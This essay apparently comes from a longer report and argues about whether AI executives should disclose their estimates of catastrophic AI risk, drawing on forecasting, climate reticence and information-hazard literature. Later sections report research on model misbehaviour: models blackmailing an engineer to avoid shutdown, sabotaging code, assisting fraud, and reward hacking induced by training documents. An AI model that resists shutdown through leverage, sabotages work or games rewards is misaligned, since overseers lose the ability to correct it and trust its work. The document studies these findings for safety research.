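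Someone can arrive at such a figure by averaging over competing theories. Suppose an executive is 90 percent confident in an optimistic theory on which the chance of extinction by 2050 is 0.1 percent, and gives the remaining 10 percent to a pessimistic theory on which the chance is 50 percent. Her overall credence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5 percent. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* warns that averages like this can mislead when the possibilities are so far apart. Neither theory predicts 5 percent, and the figure depends mostly on how much weight she gives the pessimistic one. That weight may be a guess, but listeners would still learn something about her beliefs if she shared it.

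Other people have no estimate to give. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 percent. Others considered it low, and a third group thought too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The undercutting argument succeeds for an executive who shares the third group's view, as it does for Wolfe at OpenAI.

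### When a rough estimate is good enough

An unreliable estimate can still help someone decide what to do. A precaution is worth taking, in terms of expected cost, if

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *C* is the cost of the precaution, and *L* is the avoidable loss, meaning the part of the expected damage from a catastrophe that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose governments are considering a $400 billion safety program to help prevent a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. They value each life at a deliberately low $1 million, so the total loss would be $800 trillion. They expect the program to reduce the risk by a tenth, for example from 20 percent to 18 percent, which makes the avoidable loss $80 trillion. The program is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 0.4 / 80, or 0.5 percent. For a second program that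 has the same effect but costs $4 trillion, the threshold is 5 percent.

| Estimated probability | Expected loss avoided | $400 billion program | $4 trillion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.08 trillion | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 1% | $0.8 trillion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | $8 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 30% | $24 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |

Advisers who put the risk at 1 percent and 30 percent should both support the cheaper program, because it is worth buying if the risk is above 0.5 percent. If every credible estimate is above that threshold, governments don't need to know which is right. The estimates don't settle whether to buy the expensive program, because they fall on both sides of its 5 percent threshold. Other rules can divide the same estimates differently. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks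 for managing risk treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Under those frameworks, an estimate of 1 percent over that period would call for a different response from one of 30 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, the threshold falls almost to zero and any estimate seems to justify any precaution, much as Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief. The example avoids this problem by counting a fixed number of deaths. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better reason than a guess. That objection still applies, because even an ordinary calculation can seem to justify drastic measures at 1 percent. The example's assumption that the program reduces the risk by a tenth is also a guess. The two recommend policies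 that would be useful across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

That advice would favor cheap precautions over expensive ones, but it isn't a reason to keep estimates private. A government can't choose policies that suit the whole range of informed opinion if some of the best-informed people won't share their opinions. A reader who commented on the essay also pointed out that the uncertainty applies to arguments against restrictions too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

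### What the estimate shows about the person who gives it

An executive's stated probability of catastrophe can be evidence about the danger from AI and also about her. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize such estimates as evidence about the danger. They write that the tournament's figures mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". That is a serious defect in a forecast, but the public has reason to know how much someone who runs an AI company worries about AI.

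Suppose two companies publish the same test results. The head of one privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2036 at 20 percent, and the head of the other puts it at 0.1 percent. Even if both numbers are worthless as forecasts, a regulator who learned them could ask the first executive whether her safety budget matches her fears and why she keeps building. She may think that less careful rivals would take over if she stopped. The regulator could also ask the second executive why he thinks the risk is so low.

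An inaccurate probability can still show how seriously the speaker takes the risk. Someone who sincerely says 20 percent does not consider the risk negligible. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 percent, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even a listener who thinks that figure is absurd learns that a member of OpenAI's staff is deeply alarmed.

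A stated probability can also misrepresent what someone believes. A person whose answer would change a million-fold with the format of the question may have no settled belief to report. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some people in AI safety quote a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. Listeners can also misread a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which baffled experts. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug.

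Because of these problems, an executive's figure probably can't distinguish 15 percent from 20 percent, but it can show whether she thinks the danger is remote or a serious possibility within a few decades. An executive has probably thought about the question for longer than most survey respondents have, so her answer should depend less on the wording. If she worries about being misunderstood, she can explain how she arrived at the figure, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they say forecasts may be useful to companies.

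Someone who distrusts numbers can state a belief in words. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but they admire it for being blunt and giving no figure. Ibrahim's "not zero" is also in words, but it is very weak, because both someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who expects extinction could say it. Even if every estimate is a guess, Ibrahim could say whether hers is closer to one in a million or one in five.

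## Conditional forecasts, ranges and other ways to state an uncertain belief

An executive can value their own estimate and still object to stating it as a single percentage. Amodei made this objection on CNN in September 2026, when Cooper asked him for the chance of AI killing all humans. According to the long transcript in The Tribune, he said that a figure such as 10 percent "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", and that asking which paths go well and which go badly is more illuminating. He said "the chance of something going wrong is very low" on the right paths but "could be even higher than that" on the wrong ones, apparently meaning higher than 10 percent. He wanted people to focus on "our agency", and said that taking the right paths requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together. He also warned against going too slowly, because then "the wrong people will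 be in charge of the technology".

Amodei already disliked such questions in September 2025. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he replied "I really hate that term" but still gave his estimate of 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that he gave a 75 percent chance of things going "really, really well". A year later he told Cooper that he used to talk that way because it was easy.

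It is unclear from the transcripts whether his remark that the chance is "not all that high" was his view when he spoke. In The Tribune's version, the remark is part of the sentence about how he used to talk, but in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* it starts a new sentence.

### What a single percentage leaves out

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, such as catastrophe given that companies and governments fail to coordinate. The law of total probability connects conditional figures to the overall one:

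*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe | coordination) × *P*(coordination) + *P*(catastrophe | no coordination) × *P*(no coordination)

A hypothetical executive defines catastrophe as human extinction by 2050. She puts its probability at 2 percent with coordination and 40 percent without, and she thinks coordination has a 40 percent chance of happening. Her overall probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.248, or about 25 percent.

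Amodei is right that the separate estimates are more useful than the overall one. A colleague of hers who put extinction at 24 percent with coordination and 25 percent without would also estimate about 25 percent overall. He would see little point in a treaty, but she thinks a successful one would cut the risk by 38 percentage points. By her figures, partial progress would also help. If diplomats raised the chance of coordination from 40 to 70 percent, her overall estimate would fall to about 13 percent.

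But Amodei gave Cooper only the outline of such a forecast. People with very different beliefs could all agree that the risk is very low on the right path and above 10 percent on the wrong one:

| Speaker | Extinction risk with coordination | Extinction risk without it | Chance of coordination | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects coordination | 1% | 15% | 90% | 2% |
| The executive in the example | 2% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
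| Expects no coordination | 1% | 60% | 10% | 54% |

If a speaker says neither how likely extinction is on each path nor how likely each path is, listeners can't tell whether the speaker thinks extinction is very unlikely or more likely than not.

The sum also works only if every term concerns the same outcome. Cooper asked about AI killing all humans. When Amodei said that going too slowly would make it very likely that things go wrong, he may have been thinking of a dictatorship with powerful AI, which is a different outcome. To include his warning, a forecast would need a third path and a single definition of "wrong" for all three.

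### Whether a participant should forecast the path

Amodei has a better reason to omit the chance of coordination than to omit the other figures, because he will help decide whether it happens. It is odd to forecast one's own choices; a smoker deciding whether to quit gains little from calculating the odds that she will, and a low number might become an excuse to stop trying. A chief executive who announced that coordination had a 10 percent chance might discourage the rivals he needs to persuade.

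A passenger can't control whether the driver brakes, so for the passenger it is largely a matter of chance. People with no influence over AI companies are in a similar position, and they need to know the overall danger, including the danger that the companies choose badly. Amodei could also leave his own conduct aside and forecast everyone else's. He partly did this with Cooper, when he admitted that the later steps of his plan for slowing AI development were harder than the first and that "we may not succeed".

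Even if he should not state the chance of coordination, he could still give the conditional figures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, similarly projects warming for several paths of future emissions without saying how likely each path is. In its 2021 report, the best estimates for the end of the century run from 1.4°C on the lowest path to 4.4°C on the highest. Governments can see from these figures what cutting emissions would achieve.

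The IPCC bases its projections on physical models, whereas an executive's conditional figures would be personal judgments. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, objects that no validated method produces such estimates. That objection also applies to a single percentage, and a critic can examine conditional figures one at a time.

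### Five ways to express one belief

The executive in the example could express her belief in at least five forms, without claiming more precision than she has:

| Form | What she might say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "Between 10 and 40 percent by 2050" | People may quote only one end |
| Conditional pair | "2 percent with coordination, 40 percent without" | Listeners can't work out the overall risk |
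| Order of magnitude | "Nearer one in ten than one in a hundred" | Too coarse for some decisions |
| Verbal scale | "Unlikely, but far from negligible" | People read the words differently |
| What would change her mind | "I'd halve my estimate if we could reliably detect deception in our models" | Gives no starting level |

A range is more informative when the speaker explains where it comes from. This executive might think the chance of coordination is anywhere from zero to 80 percent. Her overall figure would then run from 40 percent down to about 10 percent, the range in the table. Without that explanation, a listener might think she is unsure about the technical danger rather than about whether politicians will coordinate.

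Some published figures give only one end of a range. Hubinger's "over 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 90 percent, and Musk's "as high as 20 percent" could include a risk close to zero. Journalists may also drop one end of a range. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports Hinton's full range and its 30-year period, but the headline gives only the upper end. An executive who expects this might prefer to give an order of magnitude, which is harder to quote in part.

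A conditional forecast can also be stated without a number. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Coxon told the New York City Council in October 2026 that "on the current path" humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, which "could end in human extinction". He thus put the chance of losing control above 50 percent if nothing changes. He was much less specific about extinction, since "could" fits almost any probability above zero. He set no date for either outcome.

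### How audiences respond to uncertainty

An executive might fear that people will trust her less if she admits how unsure she is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a version of this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read about topics such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range around it or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

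This is encouraging for an executive who gives a range, though only indirectly. Statisticians can measure unemployment and give narrow ranges for it, but nobody has measured the chance of human extinction. A range of 10 to 40 percent might reduce trust in a speaker more than a range of a few thousand jobs would.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues studied the use of words in place of numbers. IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" means one below 10 percent. In 2009 Budescu's team showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50 percent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were closer to the IPCC's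 definitions when the number appeared beside the phrase than when they had to look it up in a separate table.

If people treat statements about AI the same way, an executive who puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent, but says "very unlikely" because a number might sound alarming, could leave her listeners more worried than the number would have. An executive who privately thinks loss of control is 95 percent likely, but says "very likely," would leave listeners less worried than he is. Either could avoid this by including the figure in the same sentence.

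### Reticence in climate science

Climate research offers a precedent for experts understating a danger without a commercial reason. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, then head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued that his colleagues' professional caution was keeping the public from learning how fast the ice sheets might disintegrate. He recalled a glaciologist predicting that the whole Greenland ice sheet would go down a hole that was draining its meltwater. Hansen thought that researchers reported their measurements well but were slow to draw the conclusions the public needed. Coxon similarly claims that AI executives speak more fearfully in private.

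Hansen roughly estimated that the sea would rise by about 5 meters by 2095 if melting ice sheets added 1 centimeter in the decade after 2005 and that amount doubled every decade. He conceded that he couldn't prove the doubling time. His figure now looks much too high, since the IPCC's 2021 report put the likely rise by 2100 at roughly 0.6 to 1 meter on the highest emissions path. But the IPCC's own 2007 projections, which went no higher than 59 centimeters, now look too low at the upper end. The IPCC acknowledged at the time that they left out future acceleration in ice flow. Readers could see why each estimate might be wrong because Hansen and the IPCC had both written down their assumptions.

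By 2021 the IPCC had found a way to report a sea level outcome whose probability its scientists couldn't agree on. It told governments that a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared past projections with later observations and concluded that scientists had underpredicted at least some important effects of warming. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to values that scientists admire, such as restraint and dispassion, which lead researchers to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Climate scientists have also overstated the effects of warming, as when the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

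So an executive who tones down her fears "to sound sensible", in Coxon's phrase, may be following a habit that careful people share rather than hiding anything for profit. That would make her more sympathetic, but her statements would be no more accurate. The climate record can't show that AI executives understate their beliefs, and Huang accuses them of the opposite. It does show one advantage of publishing a cautious estimate over publishing none, since Brysse and colleagues could detect the bias only because climate scientists had published their projections.

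### The claim that the number doesn't matter

At the hearing where Coxon testified, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none of the four companies could. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the reply "flippant at best", according to KSAT.

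Dwyer's reasoning is better than Menin acknowledged. As with the $400 billion safety program, nobody needs to choose between estimates of 1 and 20 percent if both justify the same response.

But Dwyer also described that response, saying that OpenAI should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. If a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a case that strong has to show that the chance is below 1 percent. Menin could therefore have asked whether Dwyer believed the risk from the models OpenAI was training was that low. "I don't know" would be a troubling answer, because by Dwyer's own standard the company would have no grounds to continue. The number would be relevant even if Dwyer had the whole industry's risk in mind, or if she, as head of policy, knew less about particular models than the researchers do.

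Menin also asked about Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, as Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Altman may have meant harms far smaller than a catastrophe. But anyone who proposes to trade harms for benefits, or is asked to accept that trade, needs some idea of how large and how likely the harms are.

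### How much silence uncertainty can justify

Uncertainty can justify refusing a particular form of answer, but it never justifies complete silence by itself from an executive who owes the public her view. An executive who can't distinguish a 15 percent risk from a 25 percent one should decline to choose between them, but she can give a range. One who thinks the danger depends mainly on a treaty may reasonably dislike a figure that averages over its success and failure, but she can give an estimate for each outcome. An executive who has no estimate at all can say so, and her listeners will learn that someone in charge of the technology doesn't know how dangerous it is.

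In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lawfare, a site about law and national security, Amodei similarly argued that people must plan as well as they can even though nobody can be sure what will happen. He also wanted the search for evidence of danger to be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". An executive can apply that standard by naming, before a test, the results that would raise or lower her estimate. Outsiders could then check whether she changed her mind when the results came in, even if she never gave them a number.

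## Hazardous technical detail and overall judgments of risk

An executive who explains her estimate of catastrophic risk may have to describe weaknesses in her company's models that someone could exploit. That is a reason to be careful about the explanation, but not to withhold the estimate itself, unless the estimate could help someone do harm or cause harm by becoming known.

### Types of information hazard

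The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He classified these hazards partly by how the information reaches people. Four of his types matter for statements about AI risk:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
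- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Someone with the right training who heard that nuclear fission could power a bomb might work out the rest.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something that is already public. If a government talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses make the best weapons.
- A *signaling hazard* comes from what a statement suggests about the speaker. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because they don't want people to take them for cranks.

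The synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, created an attention hazard. The researchers published their methods, and Esvelt argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that media coverage then increased the danger by explaining what those methods made possible.

An executive who gives only her estimate of the risk reveals no technical data, and the idea that AI might kill everyone is old. Her estimate could still draw attention to AI's power or damage her reputation. But Bostrom didn't try to measure how common or serious such harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a statement an information hazard doesn't show that anyone should suppress it. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir he called "rather dull",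 made it a bestseller.

### How biosecurity researchers decide what to withhold

Biologists have more experience than AI companies of deciding what to withhold. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biological information doesn't divide neatly into safe and dangerous, because much of it can help both doctors and attackers. Their advice amounts to four questions:

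1. What would a malicious reader gain?
2. How much of that is already public?
3. What would defenders gain?
4. Would a partial release give defenders most of the benefit?

Building a weapon usually takes several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to publish. The danger also depends on who the likely attackers are. A sophisticated government can probably rediscover an easy result, but the same result might help an amateur complete a step he could not have managed alone. Lewis and colleagues usually recommend caution when the size of a hazard is unclear, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

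The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 shows how hard these questions can be. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but by 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team in the Netherlands had made the virus contagious among mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication.

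Critics feared that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for an attacker to create a dangerous strain. Fouchier's paper combined mutations that all existed already in wild bird flu, but not together in one strain. The paper could also help health agencies monitor wild viruses for those mutations.

In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials struggled to devise another way to get those details to scientists with a legitimate need. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the main findings of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments on each side largely unresolved.

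The board openly stated its judgment that the methods were dangerous, even while it wanted to withhold them. An AI executive could likewise keep a technical detail secret and still say how worried she is. Lewis and colleagues would caution that public outcry over research can show attackers which approaches experts fear most, but that caution applies more to criticism of a particular method than to a general estimate of risk.

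Secrecy can also keep a mistake from being corrected. Researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins didn't work against it. As a result, few other groups could study the toxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Critics likewise can't correct an executive's mistaken estimate of risk if she keeps it to herself.

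### A ladder of statements about AI

The four questions also apply to statements about AI, from the most technical to the most general. One example comes from Anthropic's tests of how models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In some, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases.

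| Statement | What a malicious reader gains | What other people gain | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for exploiting a weakness that nobody has fixed | A tool he can use immediately | The developer can fix the weakness | Tell the developer, and publish after the fix |
| "Some models resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down" | A hint about where to look | Other companies can test their own models | Publish, leaving out any details that would help an attacker |
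| "One model did this in up to 96 percent of cases" | Very little | A measure of how serious the problem is | Publish |
| "I think the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is above 10 percent" | Nothing he can use | An insider's overall judgment | Publish |

A statement loses most of its hazard when it leaves out how to cause harm. For example, an estimated 10 percent chance of catastrophe could rest on a fear of engineered viruses or of deceptive models, but nobody could derive a method for causing harm from the number.

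A test result can still be dangerous if it shows attackers which model to use. For example, a company might announce that a model already on sale gave useful help with weapons in 40 percent of tests. The company could avoid this danger by fixing or withdrawing the model before publishing the result.

Anthropic already publishes a good deal that falls between hazardous technical detail and overall judgments of risk. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four more ways that frontier models misbehaved when acting on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a public report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on specific threat pathways and on secret keeping. The company comes close to an overall judgment of risk in *Teaching Claude why*, where it concedes that its audits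 can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take "catastrophic autonomous action".

Anthropic also wanted people to notice the blackmail results. A member of its alignment science team said the exercise was meant to produce something "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that publicizes a specific failure for that reason can hardly claim that a percentage estimate of catastrophic risk would reveal too much. Other developers may publish less, but they too would have to explain how an attacker could use the percentage.

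### Whether alarm speeds up the race

A statement that is useless to a terrorist might still do harm by encouraging governments, investors and rival companies to speed up the development of powerful AI. If an insider says that AI could wipe out humanity, these groups may conclude that it is powerful enough to be worth having first. Critics who dismiss such warnings as marketing similarly assume that they attract investors.

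Showing concern about a weapon has led others to pursue it. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those countries thought the weapons were useful and began developing its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons program.

Fear of a rival can also lead people to share hazardous technical information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German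 threat.

These cases show that a warning can start a race, but an AI executive in 2026 is in a different situation. Japan learned from the protocol that other governments took biological weapons seriously, and Rotblat told his colleagues about a possible weapon. Governments and investors already know that AI is powerful, partly because the companies tell them so. If an executive promises that AI will cure diseases and transform the economy but won't discuss extinction for fear of attracting competitors, she is withholding the part of her message least likely to attract them.

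Alarm can also slow people down. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. It is uncertain whether alarm would do more to slow AI development or to speed it up. An executive who fears a race could pair her risk estimate with a call for companies to slow down together.

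The argument is more persuasive when an estimate changes suddenly. If an executive raised her estimate from 5 to 40 percent the day after seeing an unreleased model, rivals would learn that the model could do something startling. She could reasonably wait and include the change in a scheduled report, but that concern wouldn't justify staying silent permanently.

In a January 2026 essay quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Amodei raises a related concern about fatalism, calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". People who think catastrophe is inevitable may well stop trying to prevent it. But an executive who puts the risk at 10 percent is saying that catastrophe probably won't happen, and she can explain what would make it even less likely.

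### One executive deciding for everyone

Suppose several executives know the same dangerous fact, and each would publish it only if she thought it would benefit the world. Even if most of them rightly judge that publication would do harm, the fact will come out if one of them makes a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

They illustrate it with a simple model. Each person estimates the value of publishing, with a random error, and publishes if her estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful disclosure to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is

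*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If publication is harmful by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates of its value, and those errors follow a normal distribution, then *p*, the chance that any one person wrongly judges publication to be beneficial, is about 16 percent. The fact then has about a 50 percent chance of coming out if four people know it, and 58 percent if five do. The model assumes that none of them is selfish or biased toward publishing.

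The hydrogen bomb is a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War by shielding policy from public scrutiny.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can discuss the decision together, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. They can also require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model with two people, each should publish only if their own estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

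This is good advice for someone deciding whether to publish instructions for making a weapon. Once one person has published them, everyone else's silence is pointless. But one executive's risk estimate doesn't reveal another's, so each still has something to disclose. An executive who stays silent now also can't prevent the shock of an insider first giving a figure, because Musk, Amodei and Hubinger have already given theirs.

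The curse can also produce too much silence because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the same problem arises when any one person can block something. Suppose five companies plan to publish their leaders' estimates together, but only if all five agree. If the plan is beneficial and each company has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will block it.

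The model's assumption that everyone acts for the common good is also doubtful for AI companies. An executive whose company is about to sell shares has a financial reason to overestimate the harm candor would do. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice makes matters worse in a group already biased against acting alone.

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. A vote that included outsiders might have gone the other way. In the case of AI extinction risk, almost everyone alive is an outsider with a stake in the decision.

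An executive can't take back a published estimate, and people were still quoting Amodei's 25 percent a year later, but she can revise it and explain why. A published pathogen sequence remains just as useful to an attacker even if its author regrets releasing it. Silence can also be irreversible, because insiders may speak up too late to affect governments' decisions about whether to permit superintelligence.

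### Whether predictions of misbehavior cause it

Language models learn partly from what people have written about AI. If much of that writing portrays AI systems as deceptive and hostile, a model playing the part of an AI might behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner set out the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* in March 2025 and proposed experiments to test it. *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues that publishing descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make AI more likely to cause it.

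Hu, Wright and colleagues had already tested the idea at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task while defeating its purpose. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In the largest model they tested, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent. Documents that said Claude never reward hacks reduced it to 3.5 percent.

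The effect was inconsistent, since one of the other models showed no increase. Realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant, also removed most of the worst effects. Hu and colleagues called the results preliminary and noted that they had used an unnaturally large volume of documents.

In a larger test, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared models whose training text differed in what it included about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems. Two were also trained on invented documents, about 1 percent of their training text, in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these.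 The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios similar to the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misaligned AI to the training data had a small effect that didn't extend to other scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on these documents misbehaved less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. But when the researchers added such documents only late in training, some of the increase in misbehavior remained after post-training.

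The second row is the best evidence that writing about AI can do harm, because removing most of it from the training text lowered misalignment by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter flagged about 9 percent of the main training text, from general discussion of AI to stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from experts' warnings, let alone from their probability estimates. It also relied on simple two-choice questions, and training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run to check for chance differences.

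Later research at Anthropic suggests that the problem can affect commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail largely because their safety training hadn't prepared them to act autonomously, so they relied on expectations from earlier training. The researchers thought the models had most likely learned these expectations from science fiction. In a post on X, Anthropic went further and called internet text that portrays AI as evil "the original source of the behaviour", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

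The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, which reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that positive text helps, but they didn't test whether removing negative text would have prevented the blackmail. Turner himself has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

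Even if the effect is real, one executive's estimate would add little to it. If 100,000 web pages repeated her figure, and each contained 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), they would total 100 million tokens. That is a fiftieth of the 5 billion that Tice and colleagues added in the main stage of training, and commercial models train on far more text than theirs. The comparison is rough, because the effect may depend on the amount of such text rather than its share. Still, a percentage gives a model no behavior to imitate, unlike the added text, which described AI systems choosing to misbehave and explained why.

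AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* defends publishing detailed accounts of how AI might go wrong. The group, which wrote one such scenario, argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than early training does. Kutasov and colleagues' findings weaken that argument for situations that post-training doesn't cover. The group's other points are stronger. It writes that any single text is a "drop in the ocean", and that if training on such texts proves to be a serious problem, developers should clean their training data instead of asking everyone to stop discussing AI risk.

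An AI executive is unusually well placed to act on that suggestion because her company chooses its models' training text. The company can leave her interviews out or add stories about well-behaved AI. Adding such stories worked better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment. She can't make rivals do the same, but the method is public and could make their models safer too.

### Telling regulators in private

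An executive who still thinks publishing her estimate is too dangerous could give it to a regulator in confidence. That would avoid the training problem unless the estimate leaked. It would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because a regulator could compare estimates from several companies and decide what to release. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to institutions in this way, although they warn that in international matters the most permissive country may decide for everyone.

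Confidential disclosure does less to prevent a race, because governments can join one. Rotblat confided only in colleagues, yet Britain started a bomb project.

A private report is usually the right choice for an unfixed weakness, as it was for the bridge engineer's sensor readings. But it only partly fulfills the duty to disclose an overall estimate of risk. A regulator can demand stronger safeguards, but voters can't give the informed collective consent that Häggström calls for if they never learn what the regulator knows.

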